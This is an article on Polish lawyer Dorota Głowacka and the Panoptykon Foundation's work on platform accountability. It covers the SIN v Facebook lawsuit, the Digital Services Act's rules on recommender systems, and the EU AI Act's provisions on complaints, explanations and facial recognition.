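# Dorota Głowacka of Panoptykon on the EU AI Act and algorithmic accountability

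## Who Dorota Głowacka is and what Panoptykon does

Dorota Głowacka is a Polish lawyer at the Panoptykon Foundation, a digital-rights organisation in Warsaw. She works on freedom of expression, privacy and the regulation of large technology companies, both by handling test cases in court and by lobbying for changes in the law. Much of her work concerns the power of platforms such as Facebook over what people can publish and read online, and what they can do when a platform uses that power against them.

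Two EU laws now cover much of this area. The Digital Services Act (DSA) of 2022 sets out the duties of online platforms. The AI Act of 2024 bans some uses of artificial intelligence and sets duties for others according to their risk. Panoptykon campaigned on both, but Głowacka's public work is mostly about platforms. Colleagues and coalitions wrote the foundation's main texts on the AI Act.

The Panoptykon Foundation's undated *Our team* page, online in January 2026, lists Głowacka as Advocacy & Litigation Expert. Whether she still held the post at the end of that year is unconfirmed.

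### From media freedom to platforms

Głowacka studied law at the University of Łódź and stayed on for doctoral studies. Festivāls LAMPA's *Dorota Głowacka*, a speaker biography from a Latvian discussion festival, was written when she was a PhD candidate in international law there and a lawyer at the Helsinki Foundation for Human Rights in Warsaw. At the foundation, she coordinated the Observatory of Media Freedom in Poland, a project on free expression in traditional media and online. She also served as a national expert for the research network of the EU's Agency for Fundamental Rights and coordinated a working group on data protection and privacy in a Council of Europe project.

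She spoke at a public debate about Facebook in November 2016. Adam Bodnar, then Poland's Ombudsman and a former colleague of hers at the Helsinki Foundation, called the debate after Facebook blocked pages belonging to Polish nationalist groups. His office published the transcript, Biuro Rzecznika Praw Obywatelskich's *Stenogram debaty „Facebook”* (2016), which records her thinking about platforms in those years in some detail. Bodnar told the audience that he had first seen a private company enforcing terms its users had accepted, but had grown less sure as he considered how much public debate ran through that one company. Facebook did not attend and sent a letter objecting to a discussion of a single service.

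Głowacka immediately moved the discussion away from the nationalists, saying that the same thing happened to content from across the political spectrum. Her examples were photographs of women breastfeeding, a picture of a plus-size model that Facebook had blocked in Australia for promoting an unhealthy lifestyle, and a French lawsuit over a blocked image of Gustave Courbet's nude *The Origin of the World*. She then borrowed a principle from *Google Spain*, the 2014 judgment in which the EU's highest court let people ask a search engine to remove certain results about them. As she read it, internet companies are private, but they have so much influence over the flow of information that they should take their users' fundamental rights into account. The state should ensure that they do and give people an effective way to enforce those rights.

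At the time, Polish rules implementing the EU's e-commerce directive protected a company hosting other people's content from liability for unlawful material if it blocked the material once it knew of it. A company that received a complaint therefore ran a legal risk by leaving a post up and almost none by taking a lawful post down. To correct this imbalance, Głowacka proposed a "counter-notice" procedure, in which the company would tell the author about the block and let them contest it. She left open whether this should happen before or after blocking. Either way, the company would hear from both sides and might make a better decision.

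She said counter-notice was a first step, since "a private arbiter" would still be deciding in a fairly arbitrary way, and some form of state control would remain necessary. She spoke for a few minutes and did not specify whether she meant a court, a regulator or something else.

Marcin Olender, who represented Google at the debate, agreed with Głowacka that companies had more incentive to remove reported content than to keep it. In his experience, though, YouTube received more complaints about videos it had left up than about those it had removed. A speaker from Ordo Iuris, a conservative legal institute, agreed with Głowacka on little else but asked for much the same notice and appeal procedure.

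State control was the harder part of her position to defend. Paweł Knut of the Campaign Against Homophobia pointed out that Facebook's hate speech rules, at least in principle, protected sexual minorities better than the Polish criminal code did. If the state's standard replaced the company's, some people would lose protection. Joanna Grabarczyk of the group HejtStop said that, in her experience, targets of online abuse sometimes waited a month or even half a year for content to be removed. A right of reply before blocking could make that wait longer. Both points suggest that the value of outside control depends on which rules the controller applies and how quickly, but neither rules out a right to be given reasons and to appeal.

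Algorithms were a minor topic in the debate. Olender mentioned that an automated system had mistakenly removed from YouTube a recording of a European Parliament discussion about fighting terrorism, apparently because of its subject. Krzysztof Izdebski, of a foundation that works on open government, worried about software that would judge whether an article was true. Głowacka spoke about blocking and did not discuss how platforms rank what they leave up. Her later work on recommender systems, the algorithms that select and order what each user sees, applies the same concern with private control over information to a less visible kind of decision. Her 2016 remarks relate more directly to litigation. EDRi's *Panoptykon Foundation*, a collection of posts about the organisation, includes one on a lawsuit against Facebook for deleting accounts and groups without warning or explanation, nearly the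 same complaint she had described in 2016.

### The Panoptykon Foundation

Panoptykon existed before Głowacka became involved with it. A group of lawyers set it up in April 2009 to oppose surveillance, and for the first year two of them, Katarzyna Szymielewicz and Małgorzata Szumańska, ran it unpaid after working hours, as the foundation recalled in EDRi's *Member in the Spotlight* (2017). It first intervened over the passenger data that Warsaw's public transport system was collecting. The Panoptykon Foundation's *What is Panoptykon* traces the ironic name to Jeremy Bentham's eighteenth-century design for a prison in which inmates can never tell whether the guard in the central tower is watching, and so behave as if he always were.

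The foundation began as a watchdog, reviewing draft laws about the internet and databases and warning about those it thought dangerous. This is still the core of its work. The Panoptykon Foundation's *Our work* also lists recommendations for new legislation, research with outside experts, and strategic litigation, which means choosing or supporting a case because the judgment could change the position of many people besides the claimant. One such case ended in May 2024 at the European Court of Human Rights, which found that Poland's rules on secret surveillance and the retention of communications data violated the right to privacy. The Panoptykon Foundation's *Publications* credits the application to a human rights lawyer and activists from Panoptykon, Głowacka's present employer, and the Helsinki Foundation, her former one.

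Panoptykon worked on algorithmic decisions well before the AI Act. By 2017 it counted the profiling of people who use public services among the subjects it had brought into Polish debate. Polish job centres had been sorting unemployed people into categories that determined what help they could get, and Ashoka, an international network of social entrepreneurs, credits Panoptykon with helping to end the practice. It also credits Szymielewicz with coordinating the introduction of a Polish law that lets loan applicants learn how a lender may have profiled them. Szymielewicz is a member of Ashoka, so its list of successes is closer to a friendly profile than to an independent assessment. The list still shows that, in practice, the foundation took accountability to mean that people should be able to find out how a system reached a result about them.

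For all this the organisation is small. The Panoptykon Foundation lists ten staff on its team page, and six of them handle management, administration, communication or production. The legal and policy work falls to the other four:

| Person | Main field |
|---|---|
| Dorota Głowacka | Test cases and advocacy on the regulation of big technology companies |
| Wojciech Klicki | Surveillance by the state and the secret services, including court cases |
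| Katarzyna Szymielewicz | The foundation's strategy, and advocacy on technology companies in Poland and the EU |
| Mateusz Wrotny | Support for advocacy and for the monitoring of legislation |

None of the four has AI in their job description. Karolina Iwańska had left for the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law, where she works on platforms and artificial intelligence, and the page lists her only as an outside supporter. Another supporter, Piotr Sapieżyński, a researcher at Northeastern University in Boston, audits automated decision-making systems and helps with projects on targeted advertising. The foundation therefore gets some of the technical skill its campaigns need from outside its staff.

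Panoptykon gets part of its money from grants. One of its funders, the Sigrid Rausing Trust, keeps a profile of it titled *Panoptykon Foundation*. Panoptykon also runs a yearly campaign for the 1.5 per cent of income tax that Polish taxpayers may direct to a charity. It was still active in November 2026, when it published *Czy Palantir może szpiegować polskie wojsko*, an article on whether the American data-analysis company Palantir could spy on the Polish army.

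With ten people in Warsaw, Panoptykon cannot follow every negotiation in Brussels, so it does much of its European work through alliances. The most important is European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of European digital-rights organisations. Members share the work of reading drafts and sign joint letters, which carry more weight than a letter from one national group. Szymielewicz was EDRi's vice-president from 2012 to 2020, according to *Katarzyna Szymielewicz*, a biography published by the EDPS, the EU's own data protection supervisor. Panoptykon also campaigns with People vs Big Tech, a coalition of groups that want stricter rules for the largest platforms. Szymielewicz has also sat on a council that advises the Polish government on digital affairs, and she was a consultant to the digital ministry in 2024 and 2025.

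All of this makes it easy to credit Głowacka with views that she may share but never expressed. A view can be attributed to her where she signed the text or a source quotes her. An unsigned Panoptykon text gives the foundation's position, an article by Szymielewicz or Klicki gives its author's, and a joint letter gives what its signatories could agree on, which is often less than any one of them wanted. Głowacka's job alone does not make her the author of the foundation's position, even on platforms, since Szymielewicz coordinates advocacy in the same field. She is also easy to confuse with other people called Dorota Głowacka, several of whom are academics.

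### Two EU laws and the authorities behind them

The DSA and the AI Act are EU regulations, which apply directly in every member state. A directive, such as the one on e-commerce behind the Polish rules that Głowacka criticised in 2016, takes effect through national laws. The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposes a regulation. The directly elected European Parliament and the Council, made up of national ministers, each decide what changes they want. Negotiators from the three institutions then look for a compromise, usually in closed meetings called trilogues, and the regulation becomes law once Parliament and Council have approved the same text. This took a little under two years for the DSA and a little over three for the AI Act. Campaigners have their best chance to influence the text while members of Parliament are still drafting amendments. Once the trilogues start, outsiders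 often have to rely on leaked drafts.

The DSA regulates how platforms deal with content and accounts, and mostly leaves other laws to define what is illegal. A platform that removes a post or suspends a user must normally give reasons and offer an internal appeal. The user can also go to an independent dispute body or a court. This is close to the counter-notice Głowacka asked for in 2016, although the user usually learns of the decision only after the platform has made it. Platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU must also assess the risks that their services, including their recommender systems, pose to fundamental rights, and must offer at least one version of each recommender system that does not rely on profiling the user.

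The AI Act sorts uses of AI by the harm they could do. It bans a few, such as certain forms of social scoring. A longer list of "high-risk" uses, including credit scoring, recruitment and parts of policing, remains legal. Companies that build these high-risk systems must manage the risks, document how the systems work and make human oversight possible, and some organisations that use them have duties too. Lighter transparency rules apply to chatbots and AI-generated content, and separate rules cover general-purpose models. Social media recommender systems are not on the high-risk list, so anyone who wants to change them, as Panoptykon does, has to work mainly through the DSA.

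The DSA gives people rights directly, but authorities still have to receive complaints, investigate and impose fines. The Commission supervises the largest platforms. Each country must also appoint a Digital Services Coordinator, who takes complaints from users in that country and passes them on if the platform has its European base elsewhere, as Facebook does in Ireland. The DSA had applied in full since February 2024, but in Poland the head of the telecommunications regulator UKE took on the coordinator's role only on 6 November 2026, according to Wirtualnemedia.pl's *Od fal radiowych po cyfrowe bezpieczeństwo. Prezes UKE z nowymi uprawnieniami* (2026).

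Even with a coordinator in place, a complaint does not automatically unblock an account or restore a post, according to Ewelina Żak, who heads the UKE department responsible, in Rzeczpospolita's *Platformy społecznościowe już nie będą bezkarne. Nowe prawo wchodzi w życie* (2026). It allows the regulator to examine whether the platform is complying with the DSA. A user who wants the post back still has to go through the platform's own appeal procedure, a dispute body or a court, which leaves plenty of room for the kind of test case Głowacka works on.

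The AI Act likewise depends on national supervisors, who check systems on the market and can order a company to correct or withdraw them. In Poland, that is the job of a new body, the Commission for the Development and Safety of Artificial Intelligence (KRiBSI).

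## 2019 to 2024: challenging platforms' decisions and recommender algorithms

### SIN v Facebook

In 2016 Głowacka wanted platforms to explain their removals and hear the author's side. In 2019 Panoptykon backed a lawsuit to have a Polish court treat this as an existing legal duty. The claimant was Społeczna Inicjatywa Narkopolityki (SIN, the Civil Society Drug Policy Initiative), a charity that works in clubs, at music festivals and online. SIN practises harm reduction, which means discouraging drug use where possible and otherwise helping people use drugs with less risk to themselves.

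In 2018 Facebook removed one of SIN's groups and then its main page, which had 16,000 followers, for violating "Community Standards". Instagram removed a SIN account in January 2019. SIN appealed to Facebook without success and never learned which posts had broken which rule, according to the Panoptykon Foundation's history of the case. The foundation calls such removals "private censorship". It chose SIN partly because the charity depended on Facebook to reach its mostly young audience. Drug users often ignore advice from experts and schools, and direct contact works better with them.

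The law firm Wardyński & Partners represents SIN free of charge at Panoptykon's request. Panoptykon gives legal support and runs the publicity. Digital Freedom Fund's *Facebook's private censorship* records a grant of €65,650 for this work. Głowacka has written and spoken about the case for Panoptykon, but the firm's lawyers argue it in court.

SIN sued on 7 May 2019 under the Polish Civil Code, which protects the "personal rights" of people and organisations. These are non-financial interests such as reputation. SIN claimed that Facebook had restricted its freedom of speech and damaged its reputation by implying that its work was harmful. SIN had accepted Facebook's terms, but argued that this consent did not count because users facing a monopoly have no real choice.

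The Warsaw District Court granted interim protection in June 2019 after hearing only SIN's side. Until the trial ended, Facebook could not remove SIN's current pages, groups or posts, and it had to keep the deleted ones so that they could be restored with their comments and followers. The Panoptykon Foundation (2019) reported that the court refused to order their restoration during the trial because that would have given SIN most of what it was suing for. EAPIL's *Lawsuit Against Facebook for Violation of Personality Rights* (2022), a blog post by legal scholars, says the court did order restoration. Panoptykon's account is more likely to be right, since it would have had every reason to announce such an order.

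Facebook then returned the claim, saying that nobody on its Irish litigation team spoke Polish. SIN replied that Facebook had about 16 million Polish users and a contract in Polish with each of them. The court still made SIN pay 8,841.56 zloty, about €2,000, for an English translation. Panoptykon raised the money from donors in under five days. The first hearing took place only in February 2023. Panoptykon blamed Facebook's tactics for the delay, although its timeline also lists a slow translator and the pandemic.

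Facebook lost its appeal against the interim order in May 2021. Głowacka contributed, with Maria Wróblewska and Anna Obem, to an article on that decision, EDRi's *Who will not be blocked by Facebook?* (2021). They presented the lawsuit as a way to influence the DSA, which the European Parliament was then discussing. They also criticised a Polish government plan for a "Freedom of Speech Council" to review removals, because the council would not have been independent. Głowacka had not said in 2016 what kind of state control she wanted, but this article at least ruled out control by politicians.

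On 13 March 2024, the court ruled that Meta, Facebook's parent company, had infringed SIN's freedom of expression, its reputation and its sense of certainty and safety by removing content without giving reasons or a real chance to appeal. It ordered Meta to restore the content and apologise publicly. The Digital Freedom Fund dates the judgment to 14 March, the day Panoptykon published its article about the ruling, but that article and Wardyński & Partners' *Civil Society Drug Policy Initiative (SIN) v Meta* both date it to Wednesday 13 March.

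Meta mainly objected that the case belonged in Ireland. EU rules let a claimant sue where the harm occurred. In *eDate*, a 2011 judgment, the EU's highest court applied this to online publication and allowed people to sue where they have the centre of their interests. SIN's harm came from the removal of content, but in 2019 the Warsaw court had seen no reason to treat removal differently from publication. SIN worked in Poland, wrote mainly in Polish and lost its audience there. Meta answered that its terms of service required disputes to go to Irish courts, and EU rules generally uphold such clauses.

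The 2024 judgment rejected this on three grounds, as Panoptykon explained in EDRi's *Six years in court fighting against arbitrary censorship* (2025). The Irish clause did not yet apply when Facebook removed the page in March 2018, because the platform's terms still named American courts. EU law also allows people to defend personal rights where the infringement took place. The clause was also unfair, because Meta can hire lawyers anywhere while a user would have to litigate abroad in a foreign language.

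The timing argument is probably SIN's safest, but it does little to help someone blocked today, because that person has accepted the newer terms. The place of harm is not enough either, since a valid choice of court normally overrides it. Later users therefore depend mostly on the finding that the clause is unfair, and the Court of Appeal could uphold SIN's victory without ruling on the clause's fairness.

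Głowacka read the judgment broadly, saying in an article with Obem, published by the Panoptykon Foundation (2024), that "Facebook cannot block users without any justification" and must let them challenge a block effectively. She called earlier attempts to appeal "rather Kafkaesque". She thought Meta should have changed its practices without waiting for the court, since the DSA already required platforms to give reasons and allow appeals. But she still thought the judgment mattered because it offered a legal path to others whose accounts a platform had wrongly blocked.

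Her account fits what the court decided, but a Polish first-instance judgment does not bind other courts, and this one was not final. It also dealt with how Meta removed the content, so Meta might still be able to remove similar posts if it gave reasons and considered an appeal properly.

Meta appealed on jurisdiction and the merits. The Warsaw Court of Appeal was setting hearing dates in September 2024, but there is no known ruling. SIN's pages were still offline in May 2025, seven years after the removal.

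By then Panoptykon itself was describing lawsuits as too slow and expensive to be a practical remedy. The DSA lets users turn to out-of-court bodies instead. One of these, Appeals Centre Europe, received more than 24,000 disputes in the year to March 2026, according to its *Raport dotyczący przejrzystości* (2026), but platforms decide whether to follow its decisions. Sudden removals have also continued. Szczerbiak's *Ban na aborcję* (2026) reported that five Polish reproductive-rights groups, one with 500,000 followers, had lost their Facebook profiles for several days. In February 2026 the Polish consumer authority, UOKiK, charged Meta with possibly failing to give users effective ways to contact it (*No such number*, 2026).

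### What Głowacka expected of the DSA

Głowacka had set out her hopes for the DSA in December 2022, a month after it entered into force, in an interview with Szczęsna for NASK, a Polish state research institute. The interview, *Dezinformacja w świetle DSA*, was mainly about disinformation. Głowacka said that the EU had spent years negotiating "soft" self-regulation with the platforms before turning to binding law. In her view, the companies had gained great influence over what people see and think without matching responsibility. She said they made their money by watching users and choosing content that would hold their attention, so following a voluntary code meant acting against their own business model. But she thought the DSA could make the EU's code on disinformation easier to enforce, because regulators would take compliance with it into account when judging whether a large platform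 had done enough about its risks.

She expected the biggest improvement in the handling of illegal content. People whose reports were rejected would have a better appeal procedure, and fact-checking organisations could become "trusted flaggers", whose reports platforms must handle first. She was only cautiously optimistic about disinformation that is legal, as harmful conspiracy theories often are. Platforms would have to assess whether their algorithms favoured such material and change them if necessary, but the results would depend on untested enforcement and on whether the companies took their new duties seriously or only pretended to.

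Głowacka had "no doubt" that the DSA would have protected people less without Panoptykon, EDRi and People vs Big Tech. She was judging her own campaign, and did not name a provision it had secured. She also admitted some disappointment, saying that the political will for more radical changes had sometimes been missing. Her colleague Katarzyna Szymielewicz later recalled fighting in 2021 for one such change, an amendment to make the largest platforms accept recommender systems built by other companies. Głowacka also pointed to lobbying by technology companies, which had spent almost €30 million on it in the EU in 2021. Panoptykon's annual budget was no more than 1.5 million zloty, roughly €320,000.

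### How a feed ranks posts

By 2022 Głowacka was also concerned with how platforms order the posts they leave up. A large platform usually picks a pool of posts that a user might see, predicts how the user will react to each, turns the predictions into a score for each post, and then filters or varies the result. Cooper and Chapman's *Making Recommender Systems Work for People* describes a common design in which the system multiplies each predicted reaction by a fixed weight and adds up the results. Other systems use a neural network to calculate the score.

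Suppose, as an invented example, that a platform predicts only clicks and shares:

score = (click weight × chance of a click) + (share weight × chance of a share)

Post A explains a new bus timetable, and post B spreads an angry rumour about the bus company. The user is more likely to click on A but more likely to share B.

| | Chance of a click | Chance of a share | Score if a share counts 5 | Score if a share counts 0.5 |
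|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post A | 0.30 | 0.02 | 0.40 | 0.31 |
| Post B | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.25 |

If a click has a weight of 1, the rumour ranks first when a share has a weight of 5, and the timetable ranks first when a share has a weight of 0.5. The order changes at a share weight of 1.25, although the posts and the user stay the same. Someone at the platform has to choose the share weight, so campaigners treat ranking as a decision the company can answer for.

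Facebook made such a change around 2018, when it began counting emoji reactions, including the angry one, five times as much as a like. According to documents released by the whistleblower Frances Haugen, the new scoring rewarded divisive and misleading posts. European political parties complained that it pushed them towards more negative messages. Facebook later reversed the change, and users then saw less problematic content.

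### What the DSA requires of a feed

Article 27 requires platforms to explain the "main parameters" of their recommender systems, including which criteria matter most and why. If a platform offers several versions, users must be able to switch between them easily. The Panoptykon Foundation pointed out that the article covers all online platforms, not only the largest. It asked for the Polish translation to be corrected because it could mislead companies with millions of users.

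The other three articles apply only to the largest services. Article 34 requires them to assess "systemic risks", including risks to elections, health and fundamental rights. Article 35 requires them to reduce those risks, if necessary by changing their recommender systems, and Article 38 requires them to offer a version of those systems without profiling.

In the bus example, Article 27 would let the user find out that shares count heavily. Under Article 38, the user could choose a feed that ignored predictions about them, perhaps a chronological one. Neither article would stop the platform from using a share weight of 5 in its normal feed. To stop that, a regulator would have to show under Articles 34 and 35 that the weight contributed to a serious risk and that the platform had not done enough to reduce that risk.

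### The recommender briefings

Panoptykon tried to help regulators make that case with *Fixing Recommender Systems*, which it published with People vs Big Tech on 25 August 2023, the day the DSA began to apply to the first 19 very large services. The document lists Szymielewicz and Głowacka as its drafters, which makes it the clearest statement of Głowacka's views on algorithms.

The briefing puts forward six hypotheses about how recommender systems may cause harm. The systems may amplify content that almost breaks a platform's rules, reward users who provoke strong reactions, favour some voices over others, exploit personal vulnerabilities, encourage compulsive use, and discriminate in what they show to whom. Each hypothesis comes with questions for the platforms. For example, Głowacka and Szymielewicz asked which signals a system uses and how it weights them, and whether people spend less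 time on a platform when they switch to a chronological feed. They also asked for technical details, such as the training data and exactly what a model is trained to optimise, so that outside researchers could check a company's risk assessment.

The evidence behind the hypotheses varies in strength. According to an internal Facebook presentation from 2016, the company's recommendations led to 64% of all joins to extremist groups, but some of those people might have found the groups anyway. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, found that 71% of the YouTube videos its volunteers reported as harmful had come from recommendations. That figure means little without the share of all their viewing that came from recommendations. Mozilla's comparison with search is more useful, because it found that volunteers were 40% more likely to report a recommended video than one they had searched for.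 The best-controlled example is a study in which researchers ran job ads on Facebook with the same target audience and bidding strategy. In the most extreme cases, ads for lumber jobs reached an audience that was 90% male, and ads for supermarket cashier jobs reached one that was 85% female.

The briefing acknowledges that researchers lacked the data to separate the effects of design from "natural patterns in human behaviour". The hypotheses were therefore reasons to investigate, and the drafters hoped the platforms' risk assessments would supply the missing data.

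A follow-up, People vs Big Tech's *Prototyping User Empowerment*, proposed nine changes to what users see and control, including better ways to give feedback on posts, control over the signals that shape a feed, and "wellbeing" features. Panoptykon and People vs Big Tech led the work, but the published summary lists no individual authors, so the text cannot be attributed to Głowacka.

Panoptykon had some evidence that existing controls did not work. In December 2023 it published "Algorithms of Trauma 2", a case study of health-anxiety content on Facebook, which concluded that there was "little point" in users telling Facebook which posts they did not want to see. An earlier Panoptykon case study had concluded much the same about disturbing ads. These case studies could not establish how often the controls failed. Mozilla also found that YouTube buttons such as "Dislike" did not effectively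 prevent unwanted recommendations.

Default settings matter more if user controls do little. People vs Big Tech's *Safe by Default*, which Szymielewicz drafted with input from Głowacka, proposed that the default feed should use only interests people declare and feedback they give deliberately, with behavioural profiling off unless they turn it on. It also proposed that ranking should favour credible sources and posts that very different people like. It called on platforms to drop autoplay and infinite scroll, prompt people to think before they share, and let other companies offer feeds on their services. It recommended that platforms test all these changes first, since any change to a recommender system could cause new harm.

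### Objections and later evidence

Most people keep the settings they are given, so a new menu of choices may change little. Szymielewicz accepted much of this in *Reclaiming the Algorithm* in February 2026. Drawing on research by the Knight-Georgetown Institute in Washington, she wrote that few users choose the feeds that Article 38 requires and many of those who do switch back. She blamed the quality of the alternatives, which usually sort posts by time or popularity. That is plausible, but people may also switch back because they like personalised feeds. Meta, YouTube and TikTok have since begun to offer controls closer to what the briefings proposed, such as sliders and requests in plain language, as described in Tech and Social Cohesion's *What would you tell your algorithm (if it listened)?*. It is not yet clear whether people will use them or whether the feeds will respond.

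Platforms can also argue that clicks are better evidence of what people want than their stated intentions are. Szymielewicz answered with the institute's analogy of a party guest who eats a whole bowl of crisps. The host refills the bowl, although the guest's long-term goal is to eat healthier food. The analogy shows that what people do can differ from what they would choose on reflection, but not that it usually does. Ofcom, the British communications regulator, suggests looking for signs such as users who regret the time they spend on a service and are satisfied with tools that limit it. Cooper and Chapman, who work at the institute, propose a more direct test. Platforms often keep a "holdout" group of users who do not receive design changes. If this group were more satisfied after a long period than everyone else, the changes would have raised engagement but left users less satisfied.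 Regulators could ask platforms for the results of these experiments.

The evidence is strongest for Głowacka's 2022 worry that companies would only pretend to change. According to Szymielewicz, civil society groups found that the first risk assessments reused old material, concentrated on content moderation and largely ignored design. Cooper and Chapman report that the first audits showed platforms interpreting the "main parameters" of Article 27 in different ways. The European Commission opened proceedings over Meta's recommender systems and minors in May 2024. It later opened a case against TikTok over the 2024 Romanian presidential election and was still investigating in February 2026.

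A national court acted faster, in a case that Bits of Freedom, a Dutch digital-rights group and EDRi member, brought against Meta. The Facebook and Instagram feeds returned to the profiled version after a user had chosen the one without profiling. In October 2025, shortly before a Dutch general election, a judge in Amsterdam ordered Meta to make the choice easy to find and to keep it when the user closed and reopened the app. The judge considered that a setting that kept reverting defeated the DSA's purpose of giving users real control. The order, made in urgent proceedings, covered only the Netherlands and left profiling on by default.

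## 2021 to 2024: the campaign over rights in the AI Act

The European Commission proposed the AI Act on 21 April 2021, while Panoptykon was still trying to influence the DSA. On 23 April, Głowacka, Youngs and colleagues finished *Digital technologies as a means of repression and social control* (2021), Głowacka's main writing on AI. The study, which the European Parliament had requested, looked at how governments outside the EU use technology against their own people.

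Głowacka and Richard Youngs, of the think tank Carnegie Europe, wrote that biometric surveillance and algorithmic decisions were spreading through policing, welfare and other public services. In their view, this strained the usual idea of a "victim" in human rights law, because a system may watch or sort a whole population without any individual being able to prove harm. They wanted a binding international law on AI because they thought ethical codes gave people no "tangible protection". Some of their interviewees thought the main problem was that countries applied human rights law badly and offered few remedies.

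The study does not assess the Commission's proposal, and no known article, interview or submission on the AI Act is signed by Głowacka or quotes her. In November 2021, EDRi, Panoptykon and eight other organisations drafted *An EU Artificial Intelligence Act for Fundamental Rights*, a statement with 114 signatories. They asked for remedies for people harmed by AI, a ban on biometric identification in public places and checks on high-risk systems before use.

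The Council settled its position in December 2022, and Parliament settled its own in June 2023. Negotiators reached a deal in December 2023. Parliament approved the final text on 13 March 2024, the day SIN won its case against Meta in Warsaw.

### The right to complain

The Commission's proposal treated AI much like machinery. The "provider", the company that develops a system, had to make a safe product and the authorities had to check it, but people harmed by the system had no role in this process.

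*Sztuczna inteligencja pod kontrolą* (Łuczyn, 2022), an independent report that Panoptykon commissioned, gave a Dutch example of the harm at stake. Between 2013 and 2019 the tax administration wrongly told thousands of parents to repay childcare benefits. It relied on an AI system that treated the "wrong" nationality as a reason to investigate. The government resigned over the scandal in January 2021.

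The proposal would not have given those parents a right to complain. In May 2022, EDRi, Panoptykon and seven other organisations suggested in EDRi's *Artificial Intelligence Act Amendments* (2022) that the Act include a new chapter on the "rights of affected persons". The chapter would have given people a right not to be subject to a system that broke the Act and a right to know when a high-risk system had affected them. It would also have let them complain to a national authority, take that authority to court, and seek a remedy against the organisation using the system. Public interest groups would also have been able to complain.

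The Commission argued that other laws already provided remedies, and that better records and supervision under the Act would make those remedies more effective. The coalition replied that the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, covers only personal data and reserves its strongest protection for fully automated decisions. Discrimination law protects a limited set of characteristics, and indirect discrimination is hard to prove without seeing how a system works. This was a good answer, because the records would go to the authorities and the proposal gave affected people no way to request them.

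Article 85 of the final Act lets any person or organisation complain to the market surveillance authority if they have grounds to believe that someone has broken the Act. The complainant does not have to be the person affected, so Panoptykon can complain in its own name. The authority must take the complaint into account and follow its own procedure, but Article 85 does not require it to reach a decision or report the outcome.

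A GDPR complaint is stronger than one under Article 85 of the AI Act, because the data protection authority must tell the complainant what happened, and the complainant can go to court if it does not. Parliament wanted similar rules in the AI Act, but the final wording is closer to the Council's. Poland's Ombudsman, Rzecznik Praw Obywatelskich (2025), later read Article 85 more generously, as a legal remedy that needs a properly designed complaint procedure.

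The Act also allows approved consumer organisations to bring collective actions against companies, but that would not have helped the Dutch parents, whose dispute was with the state.

### A refused loan

Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation. How much this adds depends on the rights they already have under the GDPR.

Suppose Ewa asks a bank for a loan of 20,000 zloty. A credit agency's AI system gives her a score of 82, after taking off five points for two late phone bills. The bank normally requires 85, so it refuses the loan.

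Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions that software makes alone and that have legal or similarly serious effects. A bank may still make them if they are necessary for a contract, if the law authorises them or if the customer has explicitly agreed. When the bank relies on a contract or consent, Ewa can ask for a human to step in, give her side and contest the result. Article 15 entitles her to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

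The case is harder when an employee signs the refusal. Łuczyn warned that, on a narrow reading of the GDPR, the right to an explanation no longer applies once a human approves the algorithm's decision. The EU's highest court rejected much of that reading in *SCHUFA* in December 2023, a day before negotiators agreed on the AI Act. A German credit agency had argued that it only produced scores and that lenders made the decisions. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. In that case, Ewa could use her GDPR rights against the agency.

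In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, decided in February 2025, a mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check. The court said she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of how the credit agency had used her data to reach the result. A complex formula would not be enough, but showing how different data would have changed the result might be. The agency could tell Ewa, for example, that her score would have been 87 without the late bills. If the agency claimed the information was a trade secret, it would have to show it to a court or authority, which would decide how much she could see.

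Article 86 of the AI Act matters most when a human actually makes the decision. It covers most uses on the high-risk list, including credit scoring. If a decision based on a system's output seriously affects someone, and that person believes it has harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights, the organisation using the system (the "deployer") must explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

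| How the bank decides | Ewa's rights under the GDPR | What Article 86 adds |
|---|---|---|
| Software refuses the loan | An explanation of the score, human review and a chance to contest the result | Little, because it gives way where other EU law already provides the right |
| An employee signs but nearly always follows the agency's score | Much the same rights, but against the agency | An explanation from the bank |
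| An employee weighs the score against her payslips and sometimes overrules it | A copy of her data, but probably no right to the logic or to contest the result | An explanation from the bank of the score's role and the main reasons for refusal |

Article 86 does not entitle Ewa to a new decision, and it may not be her best option. A 2023 EU directive on consumer credit, due to apply from November 2026, provides for an explanation and a review when a lender's credit check uses automated processing. Polish borrowers already had some protection under the profiling law that Szymielewicz helped to introduce. Article 86 could therefore be more useful to people applying for jobs, university places or benefits, who often have weaker rights to an explanation under other laws.

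The campaigners had wanted the Act to go further. In *One Act to Rule Them All* (2023), published by Verfassungsblog and Panoptykon, Filip Konopczyński objected that even the most citizen-friendly draft limited explanations to high-risk systems. He thought this would weaken consumer protection as AI spread into ordinary products. The final Act kept the limit, and the EU has since postponed the duties for high-risk systems.

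### Facial recognition in public places

Remote biometric identification usually means comparing the faces of people in front of a camera with a list of faces the police are looking for. The Commission proposed banning live use by the police in public places, except to search for victims of crime, prevent serious threats and find suspects. The coalition wanted no exceptions. It also wanted the ban to cover private companies and other authorities, as well as searches of recorded footage, which it considered as harmful as live use.

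The case for exceptions is clearest when time is short. If an abductor may be taking a child through a railway station, a live search could find her before the train leaves. Supporters argued that the law could limit the technology to such emergencies and require a judge's approval.

But the cameras cannot find the child without scanning everyone else in the station. Konopczyński added that even minor exceptions could lead governments to develop or buy systems "just in case". He also pointed to reports that the technology had led to the detention of innocent people. More accurate systems would weaken the objection about detentions but not the one about governments acquiring the technology, because a camera network built for kidnappings can later be used to search for protesters. That was a prediction, though, and a law requiring strict approval might prevent some of that misuse.

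In June 2023 Parliament voted for a full ban on live identification in public places. It would have allowed searches of recorded footage only for serious crimes and with a court's permission. The governments would not accept this, and Article 5 of the final Act kept exceptions for live use by the police. They may use it to:

- search for missing people and for victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation;
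- prevent an imminent threat to life or a foreseeable terrorist attack;
- find a suspect in one of 16 types of serious crime, such as murder, rape or armed robbery, if the maximum sentence is at least four years.

The police may use live identification only to look for specific people. They need prior approval from a court or an independent authority, but in an emergency they can start first and apply within 24 hours. Live identification also remains illegal in any country that does not pass a law permitting it, which gave national organisations such as Panoptykon a second chance to oppose it.

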